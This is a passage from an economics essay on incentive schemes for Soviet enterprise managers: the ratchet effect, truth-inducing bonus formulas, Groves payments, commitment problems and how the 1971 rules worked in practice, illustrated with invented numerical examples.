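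A smaller lie would earn A's director even more. A claim of 1.11 is enough to outbid B and would earn him about 58 rubles. If planners let him lower his plan after the steel arrived, he could plan for 60 pumps and avoid the penalty.

To make the claim of 1.11 unprofitable, planners would have to raise the penalty γ from 1.3 to just over 4. But under Weitzman's percentile formula, an honest director who was unsure of his output would then choose a lower plan, one he had a 91 percent chance of meeting instead of 50 percent. If B made 1.01 pumps per ton instead of 1.1, A could outbid B with a claim of 1.02, and γ would have to be nearly 18 to deter that claim.

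B's director also has a reason to exaggerate once he expects A's to do so. If each could see the other's claim and revise his own, A's director would stop raising his claim at about 2.1 pumps per ton, where the penalty would cancel his gain from the extra steel. B's director could still profit by claiming slightly more. The steel would then go to B, the better plant, but planners would expect about 127 pumps from it and get 66. They would have to order motors without knowing how many pumps would arrive.

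In this example, planners would do better to ignore the reports. If they gave each plant 50 tons, the directors would have no reason to lie, and the two plants would make 105 pumps, compared with 104 when A's lie succeeds and 106 under the best allocation. Ignoring the reports would sacrifice more output if the plants differed more. If B made 2 pumps per ton, an equal split would produce 150 pumps, compared with 160 under the best allocation.

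Whether a director overstates or understates his productivity depends on how planners divide the steel. A's director overstates his because the more productive plant gets more steel. If planners instead gave each plant enough steel for a fixed plan of 40 pumps, he would gain by understating it. By reporting 0.8 pumps per ton, he would get 50 tons, make 50 pumps and earn 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 47 rubles, against 40 for an honest report. Soviet managers who padded their requests were responding to the second kind of rule.

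### What Loeb and Magat found

Two years after Weitzman's article, Loeb and Magat (1978) showed in *Soviet Success Indicators and Evaluation of Divisional Management* that the formula can stop inducing truthful reports when planners use those reports to allocate resources. Wang (1993) sets out the argument in *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems*, a thesis on Chinese state enterprises.

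In this model, planners divide a fixed stock of capital among several enterprises to maximize expected total output. An enterprise's output depends on its capital and on luck, and the model holds the manager's effort constant. Each manager reports how much he could make with different amounts of capital, and planners treat the reports as true. The bonus formula still induces honest reports if planners' use of a report does not affect that enterprise's own measured performance. Otherwise, honest reporting by everyone is not stable, because a manager can gain by overstating what extra capital would produce even if every other manager is honest.

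Exaggerating does not always earn a director more. If A's old machines could make only 42 pumps from 60 tons of steel, its director would earn 72 − 1.3 × 30 = 33 rubles by claiming 1.2, less than the 40 he gets by being honest. The temptation is greatest where a plant could make good use of more steel, a common situation in an economy always short of it.

Wang also reports the economist David Conn's broader argument, made in 1979, that a scheme for drawing out information cannot lead to the best allocation of resources if it pays each manager only for his own output. Adjusting α, β and γ is therefore not enough, because the bonus must also depend on what happens to the other enterprises.

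### Charging for the loss to others

One solution is a Groves payment, which charges each enterprise for the output that others lose because of its allotment. A's extra 20 tons reduce B's output by 22 pumps, so a charge of 22 rubles would leave A's director with 34.4 rubles if he lied, compared with 40 if he was honest. To set such charges, planners need every enterprise to report how its output would change with different amounts of input, and they have to calculate a separate charge for each enterprise.

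Groves (1973) proved in *Incentives in Teams* that payments of this kind can lead managers to report honestly and make the best decisions for the whole organization. His proof applies to an organization whose units affect one another only through the head's decisions and do not communicate directly. Soviet enterprises did not fit this well, because a late delivery of tires could stop a truck plant, and directors regularly made private deals. Wang adds that the payments may exceed what the enterprises produce, and that the scheme does not allow for managers who dislike risk.

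Planners may misunderstand a factory even when its reports are honest. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), Holmstrom recalls running a linear program, a method for finding the best use of limited resources, on data from a company's factories. The key step was to go back to each factory and explain the reasons for the program's results, so that he could learn what his model had missed. He says his attempt to improve the incentives for investment planning failed.

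Planners could avoid calculating charges by paying every director a share of total output. If A's and B's directors each received half, A's would earn 53 rubles by reporting honestly and 52 by lying. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* compares the two methods. When managers do not mind effort, honesty is each manager's best choice under a Groves scheme whatever the others report, but profit sharing guarantees this only if the others are honest too. For example, if B's director wrongly reported 0.9 pumps per ton, A's would gain by falsely reporting 0.8, because this would send the steel back to the better plant.

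Profit sharing also gives managers little reason to work hard. If a thousand enterprises shared profits equally, a director who made one more pump would receive a thousandth of its value.

### When honest reports cost too much

Effort causes problems for other schemes too. In *Limitations on the Use of Information Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, Miller and Murrell (1981) accepted that some schemes bring out honest reports in certain settings. But they showed that if managers' effort matters or the center counts bonuses as a cost, there may be no scheme that produces both honest reports and the best result for the center.

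The two aims can conflict. In a simple example, the director of a strong plant needs 20 rubles to compensate him for the effort of making 100 pumps, and the director of a weak plant needs 40. If planners knew which plant was which, they could pay each director only what he needs. But the strong plant's director can claim that his plant is weak and collect 40 rubles, 20 more than he needs. To get him to report honestly, planners have to pay him 40 rubles too.

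Planners could save money by ordering only 50 pumps from any plant that claimed to be weak, and paying it 20 rubles. If making half as many pumps takes half the effort, the strong plant's director would gain only 10 rubles by lying, so paying him 30 rubles would be enough to keep him honest. But planners would lose 50 pumps from every plant that really was weak. In both cases they do worse than they could if they already knew which plants were weak.

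Truth-inducing bonuses can still be useful, since accurate forecasts may be worth the extra 20 rubles. But planners have to judge a scheme by how much output they give up and how much they pay in bonuses to get honest reports, as well as by whether the reports are honest.

Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, studied how a company should divide a resource when only the division managers know how productive it would be. They criticized much of the earlier research for leaving out any reason for managers to lie. If managers do not care how much of the resource they get, headquarters can ask them how productive it would be. In the paper's model, the best method is often to let each manager choose a price from a list and to deduct the cost of his allotment from a fixed payment. Headquarters needs a more complicated version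 if the resource might run out, as was usually the case for Soviet planners.

Another difficulty arises when planners care about how income is distributed. In *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, Miller and Murrell found that only one bonus function produces an efficient outcome, in which nobody could be better off without making somebody else worse off. That function also determines how much each manager earns. If the planners' objective includes the distribution of income, no optimal bonus function exists. Soviet authorities' earlier adjustments to bonus funds suggest that they did care about distribution.

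### What a single indicator leaves out

Weitzman also assumes a fixed product mix, which leaves out a different problem. Suppose the lathe factory's customers need 80 standard lathes and 40 precision lathes. The director plans for 120 lathes and falls behind, so he makes 120 standard ones, which take less time. Output matches his forecast exactly and the factory earns its full 70,000 rubles, but customers do not get the 40 precision lathes they need.

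He can also reach the plan by lowering quality. If he has planned for 130 lathes but is likely to finish only 120, the factory will lose 13,000 rubles of its planned bonus. He could make up the shortfall of 10 lathes by skipping the final tests on the 30 due in December. If each untested lathe cost its buyer 1,000 rubles in repairs, the factory would keep the 13,000 rubles and its customers would lose 30,000.

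Weitzman welcomed extra effort to close a gap, but planners can't tell from an output figure whether the director worked harder or skipped the tests. The temptation to skip them grows with γ, so it would be strongest for the basic goods that Weitzman thought needed a high γ. Poor steel can damage the products of every factory that uses it.

Costs are also easy to neglect. Wang describes a model by Edward Ames from 1965 in which a manager cares about both output and profit. If output has weight *a* and profit has weight 1 − *a*, the manager keeps producing until:

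cost of one more unit = price + *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

If a pump sells for 10 rubles and *a* is 0.8, he will spend up to 14 rubles to make another one. The last pump loses the enterprise 4 rubles, but he counts that loss as only 0.8, which the weight on output offsets. With no weight on output, he would stop when another pump cost 10 rubles. The extra spending is useful if the official price is 4 rubles too low, but wasteful if the price is right.

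Paying only for profit would therefore not have solved the problem in the Soviet economy. Official prices often had little to do with what goods were worth, so a profitable product was not necessarily useful. Wang, drawing on work by Trevor Buck, links the emphasis on output to the same weakness. Planners had to balance quantities without the help of prices and were reluctant to let any enterprise fall short, so they most wanted to reward output.

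Planners could apply the formula to several indicators at once, for example by paying 1,000 rubles for each planned lathe and 500 for each percentage point of lathes that pass inspection. The director could then gain by forecasting both accurately. But he would still make another lathe if it lowered the pass rate by one point, because he would gain 1,000 rubles and lose 500. If that point were worth 2,000 rubles to customers, this would be a bad exchange. Planners would need to know the value of each indicator, and anything they did not measure, such as prompt repairs, would still earn the director nothing.

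Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* examines how to pay someone who has several tasks. At the lathe factory, planners could reduce the output bonus. If they cut α, β and γ to a tenth, the director would save the factory only 1,300 rubles by skipping the December tests, instead of 13,000, so he would have less reason to skip them. But he would also have less reason to work hard, and he would lose less by giving planners a careless or dishonest forecast.

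## Why the formula fails when planners learn from the answers

The 1971 formula pays a director most for an honest plan, provided that the plan has no effect on later years. But a plan also shows planners what the factory can make, and they may use it to set the next tentative target. A simple ratchet attached to Weitzman's formula gives an idea of how much this matters. The rule and the figures are invented:

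next tentative target = this year's tentative target + λ × (plan − this year's tentative target)

The tentative bonus fund stays the same from year to year.

### The formula with a ratchet attached

Suppose a director plans for one lathe fewer than he will make. He loses β − α this year, because the factory earns the lower rate for that lathe. But his tentative target is then lower by λ next year, by λ(1−λ) the year after, and so on, and each unit off the tentative target is worth β to him. These savings add up in the same way as the losses from the ordinary ratchet:

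cost of understating by one unit = β − α

later saving = βλ/(r+λ)

At the lathe factory, β is 1,000 rubles and α is 700. If the interest rate r is 0.1 and λ is 0.4, understating by one lathe costs the director 300 rubles now and saves him 800 later.

The next table follows a factory that can make 120 lathes every year. It starts with a tentative target of 100 and a bonus fund of 50,000 rubles. One director always plans for 120 lathes and the other always accepts the target of 100, but both make 120.

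| Year | Honest director's tentative target | Honest director's bonus, in rubles | Other director's bonus, in rubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 70,000 | 64,000 |
| 2 | 108.0 | 62,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 112.8 | 57,200 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 115.7 | 54,300 | 64,000 |
| 5 | 117.4 | 52,600 | 64,000 |

The honest director is ahead for two years and behind from the third. A director who lied more, planning for only 80 lathes every year and making 120, would do better still. His bonus would start at 58,000 rubles and rise toward 78,000 as his tentative target fell. He would be stopped only if the planners refused to accept such an absurdly low plan.

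Honesty pays only if the later saving is smaller than the immediate cost, which requires:

λ < r × (β − α) ÷ α

With these rates, λ has to be below about 0.043, so planners could add only about 4 lathes to the next target for every 100 by which a plan exceeded the current target. The table gives the highest λ at which managers still gain from reporting honestly, with β at 1.

| Interest rate r | α = 0.7 | α = 0.3 |
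|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | any λ up to 1 |

Lowering α helps because a director who hides capacity in his plan then earns little for using it. The Soviet rules allowed this, since they set only an upper limit on α. But a low α also gives an honest director little reason to make an extra lathe if the year goes better than he expected.

These limits apply to a director who is certain of his output. One who is unsure will report less as soon as λ rises above zero. With γ at 1.3, a director who expects anything from 100 to 140 lathes would plan for 120 without the ratchet. A λ of 0.01 lowers his plan to 114, and a λ of 0.043 lowers it to 100, the least he could make.

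Planners might notice that a factory always beats its plan and base the next tentative target on its output instead of its plan. The director then has no reason to misstate his plan, but he has a reason to make fewer lathes. Each lathe he plans and makes earns him 1,000 rubles now and costs him 800 later, so he stops when the next one takes 200 rubles' worth of effort. The planners would get accurate forecasts of output that the director had deliberately kept low.

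Planners could restore honest reporting by raising the bonus fund whenever they raised the tentative target. With λ at 0.4, adding 625 rubles to the fund for each lathe added to the target would be just enough, because a lower target would then save the director only 375 rubles a year per lathe. But the honest factory's fund would gradually rise from 50,000 rubles to 62,500, and planners would keep paying for capacity they already knew about.

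### When planners are free to change the terms

The planners in this calculation follow their rule mechanically. Freixas and colleagues studied planners who learn from an enterprise's output and then choose whatever terms suit them best. In their model, an enterprise knows whether it is weak or strong, but planners know only how likely each type is. At the start of each of two periods, planners announce a bonus rate and a quota above which it applies, and the enterprise then decides how much to produce. Planners do not commit in advance to the second period's terms.

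The bonus planners are willing to pay depends on the shadow price of output, which is the value of one more unit after allowing for the social cost of paying the enterprise. If planners knew whether an enterprise was weak or strong, they would set the bonus rate equal to the shadow price and choose a quota that made production just worthwhile for it. When they do not know, they have to set the quota low enough for a weak enterprise, which leaves a strong one with a surplus. A higher bonus rate increases that surplus, so planners set the rate somewhat below the shadow price.

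The more confident planners are that an enterprise is weak, the less they worry about overpaying a strong one, so they set a higher rate. A strong enterprise that has passed for weak therefore earns more. If it has shown its strength, planners raise the quota and take the whole surplus.

A weak enterprise earns no surplus in the second period whatever planners believe, so it produces what pays best in the first. A strong enterprise can also produce what pays it best, which reveals that it is strong, or it can copy the weak enterprise's output. It compares the bonus it loses in the first period by copying with the surplus it protects in the second.

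Freixas and colleagues worked out an example in which each extra unit takes steadily more effort than the last. In a version with invented figures, a pump has a shadow price of 1 ruble, and productivity is 1 at the weak enterprise and 1.25 at the strong one. A ruble in the second period is worth 80 kopecks in the first. Half the enterprises are weak, and every ruble paid to an enterprise has a social cost of 50 kopecks.

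At a bonus rate of 1 ruble, the weak enterprise makes 100 pumps. The strong one would do best to make 125, earning 125 rubles before allowing for the quota and spending 62.50 rubles' worth of effort. If it makes 100 instead, it earns 100 rubles for an effort of 40. Its net gain falls from 62.50 rubles to 60, so hiding its strength costs it only 2.50 rubles. If all strong enterprises hide, planners learn nothing, and the surplus that each protects in the second period is worth about 9.30 rubles today. The table shows what happens as planners raise the first-period rate.

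| Bonus rate, in rubles | Weak enterprise's output | Strong enterprise's best output | Cost of concealment, in rubles | What strong enterprises do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 125 | 2.50 | All hide |
| 1.50 | 150 | 188 | 5.63 | All hide |
| 1.95 | 195 | 244 | 9.51 | About half hide |
| 2.00 | 200 | 250 | 10.00 | All reveal themselves |

The outcome is pooling at the two lower rates and separating at a rate of 2. At that rate, concealment costs 10 rubles and would protect a surplus worth at most 10 rubles, even if planners were fully convinced that the enterprise was weak.

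At a rate of 1.95, some strong enterprises hide their strength and others reveal it. If they all revealed it, planners would take low output as proof of weakness, and a single strong enterprise could gain by hiding. If they all hid it, planners would learn nothing from low output, and hiding would give too little protection. Hiding and revealing are equally good for a strong enterprise when about half of the strong enterprises hide. Planners who see low output then think there is a two-thirds chance that the enterprise is weak.

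Full revelation in this example therefore needs a first-period bonus rate of twice the shadow price. In general, the required rate is:

shadow price × √(discount factor × strong productivity ÷ difference in productivity)

Here the discount factor is 0.8 and the difference is 0.25. The required rate would be about four times the shadow price if the strong enterprise were only 5 percent more productive than the weak one, but the shadow price would be enough if it were five times as productive. Planners can therefore easily identify an outstanding factory but have great trouble ranking similar ones.

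Planners may be better off without the answer. At a rate of 2 rubles, the weak enterprise keeps working until the last pump takes 2 rubles' worth of effort, although a pump is worth only 1 ruble. In total, its 200 pumps take as much effort as they are worth. With these figures, planners would lose about 93 rubles per enterprise in the first period, compared with the best scheme that lets strong enterprises hide their strength. Knowing each enterprise's type would gain them about 2.40 rubles in the second period, measured in first-period money. Freixas and colleagues likewise conclude that when enterprises are much alike, it is best to let them pool.

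A harsher way to separate strong and weak enterprises is to set first-period terms so tough that only a strong one will produce anything. To pass for weak, a strong enterprise would then have to stand idle, and it would lose much more than by making 100 pumps instead of 125. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the best policy over two periods even when planners would want both enterprises to produce if there were only one period. But planners lose all the weak enterprise's output in the first period, and with the figures in this example they would lose far more than they gained.

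### How the model applies to the Soviet schemes

Freixas and colleagues also compared the bonus scheme used before 1971 with the one that replaced it, plotting the reward under each against output. The old scheme's line bends once, at the target, because the bonus rises less for each unit above the target than it falls for each unit below. They drew the new scheme's line with two bends, at the lowest and highest plans the enterprise may choose.

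With only two types of enterprise and one period, the best versions of the new and old schemes perform equally well, and both beat a single bonus rate. With more than two types, the two schemes would not generally perform equally well. With a second period, both suffer from the ratchet effect, and a firm may hide what it can do by choosing an output that is not the most profitable for the current year.

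The three economists recognized that their comparison is harder on the new scheme than it should be. Their model gives every unit the same value, whether or not anyone expected it, as if planners could always buy or sell pumps at a world price, so forecasts have little use in it. Soviet planners did need forecasts, and only the new scheme made an honest forecast the single best one to give. The paper therefore shows that the new formula did not abolish the ratchet, but it does not show that the formula was a poor replacement for the old one. It also leaves open whether pretending to be weak earned an enterprise less under the new scheme than under the old one.

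### Many levels of ability

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, allowed for a continuous range of enterprise types, which is more realistic than just two. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what the project costs, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard it tries to save money. After the first period, he uses the observed cost to set new terms, and the firm can accept them or quit.

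Whatever terms the regulator offers in the first period, firms will not all reveal how efficient they are, because a firm can always imitate one that is only slightly less efficient. In the pump example, with productivities of 1 and 1.25 and a bonus rate of 1 ruble, concealment costs the strong enterprise 2.50 rubles, and it gains 10 rubles if it convinces planners it is weak. If its productivity is only 1.025, concealment costs about 3 kopecks and the gain is 1 ruble. A gap one-tenth as large makes the gain ten times smaller but the cost about eighty times smaller. As the gap shrinks toward zero, no bonus rate is high enough to make honesty more profitable than concealment.

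If the regulator offered efficient firms a large reward for revealing themselves in the first period, a less efficient firm could work unusually hard for that period, collect the reward, and quit before the tougher terms arrived. This part of the model fits private contractors better than Soviet factories, which could not quit. A Soviet director who expected to move to another post was more like a contractor in this way.

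Laffont and Tirole also found that when the regulator is already fairly sure how efficient firms are, he should generally let nearly all of them settle at the same cost. The possible exceptions are very intricate schemes in which the cost firms choose switches back and forth endlessly as efficiency rises. Laffont and Tirole could not prove that a single cost target for everyone was always best.

A common target does not necessarily reduce average effort. In one case Laffont and Tirole worked out, average effort in the first period is the same as it would be if the regulator had committed himself in advance. But efficient firms can meet the target easily, while the least efficient have to work harder than they ideally should. A researcher looking for the ratchet effect might therefore find factories with unusually similar results rather than low output overall.

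Their result still holds when a firm's efficiency changes slightly between periods. Bhaskar (2014) reports in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that James Malcomson later extended it to employers who rely on informal understandings and do not hold all the bargaining power. Planners can still learn something, because firms of very different ability can choose different costs, which may let the regulator sort them into broad groups.

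Bhaskar shows that a similar problem arises even if nobody is hiding anything at the start. Suppose a factory installs a new kind of lathe, and neither the director nor the planners know how fast it can work. If the director secretly works less hard, output is low and planners conclude that the lathe is slow. He knows that his own lack of effort lowered output, and he benefits when planners set easier terms for the next period. To prevent this, planners have to reward early output more steeply. But a steep reward tempts him to overwork, because he can collect it and then refuse the next terms if planners set them too high. In Bhaskar's model, these two temptations make it impossible to induce any effort between the minimum and the maximum in the first period.

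The problem is this severe partly because the director in the model must either stay or quit. It can disappear if planners are unsure how attractive his other options are, or if he always earns more than he could elsewhere. But the basic temptation arises with any new machine or product, so planners cannot avoid the ratchet just by setting terms before the director has learned anything.

### What a binding promise would change

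Planners could remove much of the problem through commitment, a binding promise about how today's results will affect later targets, if at all. Freixas and colleagues point out that the ability to commit never leaves planners worse off, because they can always promise to do what they would have done anyway. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the best promise is to offer the same terms in both periods and ignore whatever the firm reveals in the first, so the firm has no reason to hide information.

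As Bhaskar recounts, Robert Gibbons showed in 1986 that without a long-term commitment, incentives could not induce the more productive workers to put in an efficient amount of effort. The economist Edward Lazear had argued the same year that steep enough incentives would overcome the ratchet effect at no loss of efficiency, but Gibbons showed that this argument implicitly assumed such a commitment.

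In the pump example, planners might promise to pay the best single-year bonus rate, about 0.96 rubles, in both periods. Strong enterprises would then reveal themselves in the first period. Compared with the best scheme without a promise, planners would gain about 1 ruble per enterprise over the two periods, out of a total of about 146. The gain is small because the two types are so similar, and it is larger when enterprises differ more.

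After the first period, however, planners would know which enterprises were strong. They could then gain an average of about 3 rubles per enterprise in the second period by breaking their promise and setting new terms for each type. A director who understands this will not believe the promise and will hide his capacity as before.

Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely commit to leaving a scheme unchanged. Planners may not realize that committing would help. Even if they do, they have the power to change the scheme at any time, so a promise not to change it isn't credible. A planner may also be replaced before the period ends, and the successor may feel no obligation to keep the promise. Laffont and Tirole similarly argue that regulators have trouble committing because one administration cannot bind the next.

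A long-term plan also takes a lot of work to design, especially for thousands of enterprises. Planners learn from sources other than an enterprise's output, such as an inspector's visit or a collapse in demand for pumps. A complete promise would have to specify in advance how targets would change after every such event. Planners could avoid this work by promising to change nothing, but then they would have to keep ordering pumps that nobody needed. An exception for extraordinary situations would solve that problem, but planners could then describe an unusually productive factory as one.

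A more limited promise may sometimes be enough. Laffont and Tirole cite work by David Baron and David Besanko on a regulator who can change the terms but must treat the firm fairly in the second period. Firms can then reveal their efficiency in the first period, though the regulator may not always want them all to do so.

A reputation can also take the place of a binding rule. Bhaskar (2013), in an earlier version of the same paper, mentions the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which became known for never cutting a piece rate after learning how much its workers could produce. If a company breaks such a promise once, its workers may hold back for years. The two-period models leave out this penalty, so they probably exaggerate how hard it is for a long-lived employer to be believed. They may be more accurate for a ministry whose officials expect to move on soon.

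Roland and Sekkat argue in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market* that competition for managers can also make the state's promises more credible. A sizable private sector would help even if the state kept its own enterprises, because a manager could build a reputation and take a job elsewhere.

### Announcing the revision rule in advance

Planners can announce a rule for revising targets and stick to it, instead of keeping targets fixed or changing them at will. According to Freixas and colleagues, the main result of Holmstrom's *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model* (1982) is that revising targets in this way is generally better than fixing them, despite the ratchet effect.

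A target that never changes soon loses its purpose. If the lathe factory gets new machines and can make 200 lathes instead of 120, a permanent tentative target of 100 gives it an enormous bonus for no extra effort. If its machines wear out and it can make only 70, the same target leaves it with a bonus far below the intended one, however hard everyone works. A rule that adjusts the target to output at a moderate speed keeps the bonus reasonable, and that may justify some loss of effort or honesty.

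The speed must be very low, though, if the rule is also to preserve complete honesty. If planners choose a λ of 0.04, just under the limit for the lathe factory, the tentative target closes only 4 percent of the gap each year. After the factory's capacity rises, the target takes 17 years to close half the gap. Planners who want targets to catch up within a few years must accept some concealment or let the bonus fund rise with the target.

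The rule is also a commitment, so it has the same difficulties as any other promise, but an outsider can easily check whether it has been kept. If planners have announced a λ of 0.04 and a factory's tentative target rises by 8 lathes after a plan 20 above target, the director can see that the planners have broken the rule.

### Moving directors to new posts

Directors who expect to move soon have less to fear from the ratchet. *Job transfers and incentives in complex organizations* (Ickes and Samuelson, 1987) uses this idea to explain why organizations such as Soviet enterprises and the US military regularly transfer people who have only just learned their jobs. In their model, the employer does not know how productive each post is. Someone in an easy post holds back so that the employer will not find out. If he is going to be transferred, he can work hard, because the tougher terms will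 fall on his successor.

Transferring a director loses the skills that are useful only in his old post. Ickes and Samuelson show that transfers are worth this loss under some conditions but not others. A director of a standard brickworks can probably learn to run another one quickly, but one who has spent years solving the problems of a particular blast furnace takes much of that knowledge with him when he leaves.

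Transfers would also have to be very frequent to make the 1971 formula work. With λ at 0.4, a director who faces the same chance of moving every year reports honestly only if that chance is at least 43 percent. Even in the mid-1930s, turnover was at most 34 percent a year. Fixed three-year postings would not work either. In the first year, understating by one lathe costs the director 300 rubles and saves about 560 over the next two. In the second year, it still costs 300 and saves about 360. The director does better by reporting honestly only in the third year, just before leaving.

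Moving the director also leaves the rest of the staff in place. The chief engineer and the workers share the bonus fund and will have to meet the higher target after he has gone, so they have good reason to hide from him what the factory can do. A ministry could move several senior people at once, but it would lose even more local knowledge.

Transferring directors works best when the information they hide is about the post. If a director is exceptionally able, his reputation may follow him, and planners can set a demanding target at his next factory too. That need not cause a ratchet effect where other employers compete for able people. Bhaskar reports that Yoshitsugu Kanemoto and Bentley MacLeod showed in 1992 that the ratchet effect does not apply when workers hide their own ability rather than the ease of their jobs.

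### Comparing similar enterprises

Judging a factory partly by similar ones can restore both honest planning and effort. Suppose planners raise the next tentative target of each lathe factory in a group by λ times the group's average gap between plan and tentative target. With λ at 0.4, understating by one lathe saves a lone factory 800 rubles. In a group of two it saves each factory 400, and in a group of three about 267. Since understating still costs 300 rubles, a factory earns more by planning honestly once at least three factories share a target adjustment.

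That is a small group, but the method fails if the directors collude, as group targets for output do. Directors under the same ministry would have had many chances to collude, and each could check the others' plans afterwards. Bhaskar notes that workers press one another to hold back, which limits what an employer can learn by comparing them.

The factories also have to be alike. If two of them get new machines and the third does not, the average rises and the third receives a target it cannot reach. Its director will then ask for an exception. If planners grant exceptions based on what directors tell them, each director has a reason to make his factory look weak.

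Comparing factories can even make the ratchet worse, as Margaret Meyer and John Vickers showed in 1997. The effect depends on what the factories have in common. If they use the same new machine and nobody knows how good it is, planners can learn most of what they want to know from the other factories' results, so they rely less on any one factory's own result. But if the factories differ in capacity and share the same luck, such as a good year for steel deliveries, comparison has the opposite effect. Without it, planners cannot tell whether a factory that does well is strong or just had plenty of steel, so they raise its target cautiously. When they see that the others had the same steel and did worse, they know that it is strong. If this leads them to raise λ from 0.4 to 0.8 under the ordinary bonus, the share of his reward for an extra unit that the director keeps falls from 20 percent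 to 11 percent, and he has even more reason to hold back.

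## The scheme in Soviet practice, 1971 to 1991

The 1971 bonus formula depended on the planners' promise to keep tentative targets and bonus rates fixed for five years. Over the next twenty years the government changed the rules repeatedly, and there is good evidence that planners often broke the promise.

### Bonus funds under the 1965 reform

Part of the 1971 formula was already in the 1965 reform. Under that reform, an enterprise used its profits to build up three funds, for bonuses, social needs and the development of production. *Liberman Reforms* explains that payments into the incentive fund depended on whether the enterprise met its plan for higher sales or profits, and on the profitability it had planned. Kushnirsky reports that the reformers also set a lower rate for output above plan than for output within it. The 1971 formula does the same, with a smaller reward for an unplanned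 unit (α) than for a planned one (β).

The reformers hoped that this would lead directors to accept higher targets, but according to Kushnirsky directors set even lower ones. He thinks they tried to make up for the lower rate by exceeding their plans by more. This probably would not have worked. Suppose a director can make 1,050 units and earns 10 kopecks for each planned unit and 7 for each extra one. A plan for 1,050 earns him 105 rubles, while a plan for 950 earns him 95 + 7 = 102 rubles. Kushnirsky's other explanation is more convincing. Enterprises lost money if they missed their plans, and superiors punished the managers. If the higher plan adds a 10 percent risk of a miss, and a miss costs the director 60 rubles, he risks an average loss of 6 rubles to gain 3.

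Officials soon began to adjust the calculation to help weak enterprises. In the garment industry, the best enterprises were about four times as profitable as the worst, and sales growth depended on the quality and price of the fabric they received. Planners therefore based garment bonuses on total sales instead of growth. In coal mining, they introduced special prices, used only to calculate bonuses, that guaranteed a minimum bonus fund. According to Kushnirsky, the general aim was to enlarge the funds of unprofitable enterprises and slow the growth of other enterprises' funds. This was probably fairer, since a mine with thin seams would be unprofitable however well it was run. But it also gave directors who did unusually well some reason to expect that officials would change the method.

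The reform also left the supply system largely unchanged. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet account in the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes a time when most enterprises had not yet switched to the new incentives and the supply organizations were still working as before. It also says that faults in wholesale prices weakened the reform.

### The 1971 rules in use

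The Ninth Five-Year Plan (1971–1975) was the first to set targets for every year instead of only for the last. Each year's figure could therefore serve as a tentative target, which an enterprise could raise or lower in its annual plan. Weitzman took the rules, with their 30 percent gaps between the three rates, to be compulsory from 1971, but Kushnirsky dates the fixed rates for adjusting bonus funds from 1973. The scheme may have taken two years to come into full use, or the government may already have revised it by 1973.

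In practice the bonus depended on several targets at once. Kushnirsky gives a formula from Joseph Berliner, the economist who had interviewed Soviet emigrants, which can be written as:

bonus fund = fund set in the five-year plan + wage bill × (k₁ × extra sales growth + k₂ × extra profitability + k₃ × extra productivity growth)

"Extra" is the amount by which the enterprise's annual plan exceeds the five-year plan's figure for that year. The wage bill is from the last year before the five-year plan, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the rates.

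Suppose the wage bill is 1 million rubles, and each extra percentage point of sales growth or profitability adds 0.5 percent of the wage bill to the fund. A director who raises planned sales growth by 2 points adds 10,000 rubles. If the additional output is expensive to make and lowers profitability by 2 points, the fund loses that 10,000 rubles. The director may then see no reason to use his spare capacity, let alone reveal it.

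There are few figures on how many enterprises proposed counterplans above their tentative targets, so any judgment about how common these were rests on indirect evidence. Kushnirsky found that the yearly figures in the five-year plans for 1971–1975 and 1976–1980 were higher than the annual plans that followed. By the third year, the gap was so large that the five-year figures were practically useless. These comparisons concern plans in general, and some enterprises may well have raised their targets. But if most had, annual plans would probably have exceeded the five-year figures.

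When a tentative target was too high, the director had a strong reason to ask the ministry to lower it before submitting a plan. At the lathe factory, a tentative target of 150 instead of 100 would cut the bonus for an honest plan of 120 from 70,000 rubles to 20,000. Each time a ministry agreed to lower a target, other directors learned that the fixed targets were open to negotiation.

Counterplans were familiar enough to feature in the 1974 film *Premiia* ("The Bonus"), whose plot Nealy (2022) recounts in *Making Socialism Work*. A construction foreman refuses a bonus because his superiors had made it easy to earn by lowering the plan. With an economist's help, he draws up a counterplan to show that his brigade could work more efficiently, and presents it to the Party committee, which at first urges him to drop the matter. The film is good evidence that people knew about easy targets and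 saw the counterplan as an honest alternative, but it is not evidence of how real foremen or directors behaved.

### Changes within the five-year plan

The government changed what it rewarded during the five-year plans. In 1973 it made labor productivity a compulsory target again, after leaving it to enterprises since 1965. From 1976 it also set a target for the share of high-quality products. According to Kushnirsky, the rates of payment into the bonus fund for meeting the same target varied substantially over time, and enterprises in the same industry had different systems.

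In 1976–1977 planners developed a method that made the bonus fund depend on deliveries to individual customers. Suppose a factory plans sales of 1 million rubles. It delivers 80,000 rubles' worth more than promised to some customers and 50,000 less to others. Its total sales are 1.03 million, but under this method planners ignore the surplus and count only 950,000. Planners used the method to cut bonus funds by 128 million rubles in 1979, with little effect on deliveries. Constant changes to plans made it hard to tell which enterprises had really broken their contracts.

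Granick tested whether planners kept to the five-year figures. Using ministry data for 1971–1975, he checked whether the five-year plan's figure for a given year helped predict the sales target in that year's annual plan, and found no independent effect. He also found no serious evidence that individual enterprises had workable five-year plans, despite Soviet claims that they did. The test does not show how often individual enterprises' targets changed, because planners could in theory have changed a ministry's total while leaving many of its enterprises' targets alone. But it is strong evidence that the five-year plan did not hold planners to their earlier figures, and Granick judged the attempt to restrain the ratchet a failure.

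Ministries also changed targets within the year. Since 1967 they had been able to alter an enterprise's output plan after consulting Gosplan. Kushnirsky cites a Soviet article with figures on how many enterprises were behind on their production plans.

| Year | Behind plan after 11 months | Behind plan at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 4,200 | 1,900 |
| 1978 | 4,400 | 1,900 |
| 1979 | 6,600 | 2,800 |

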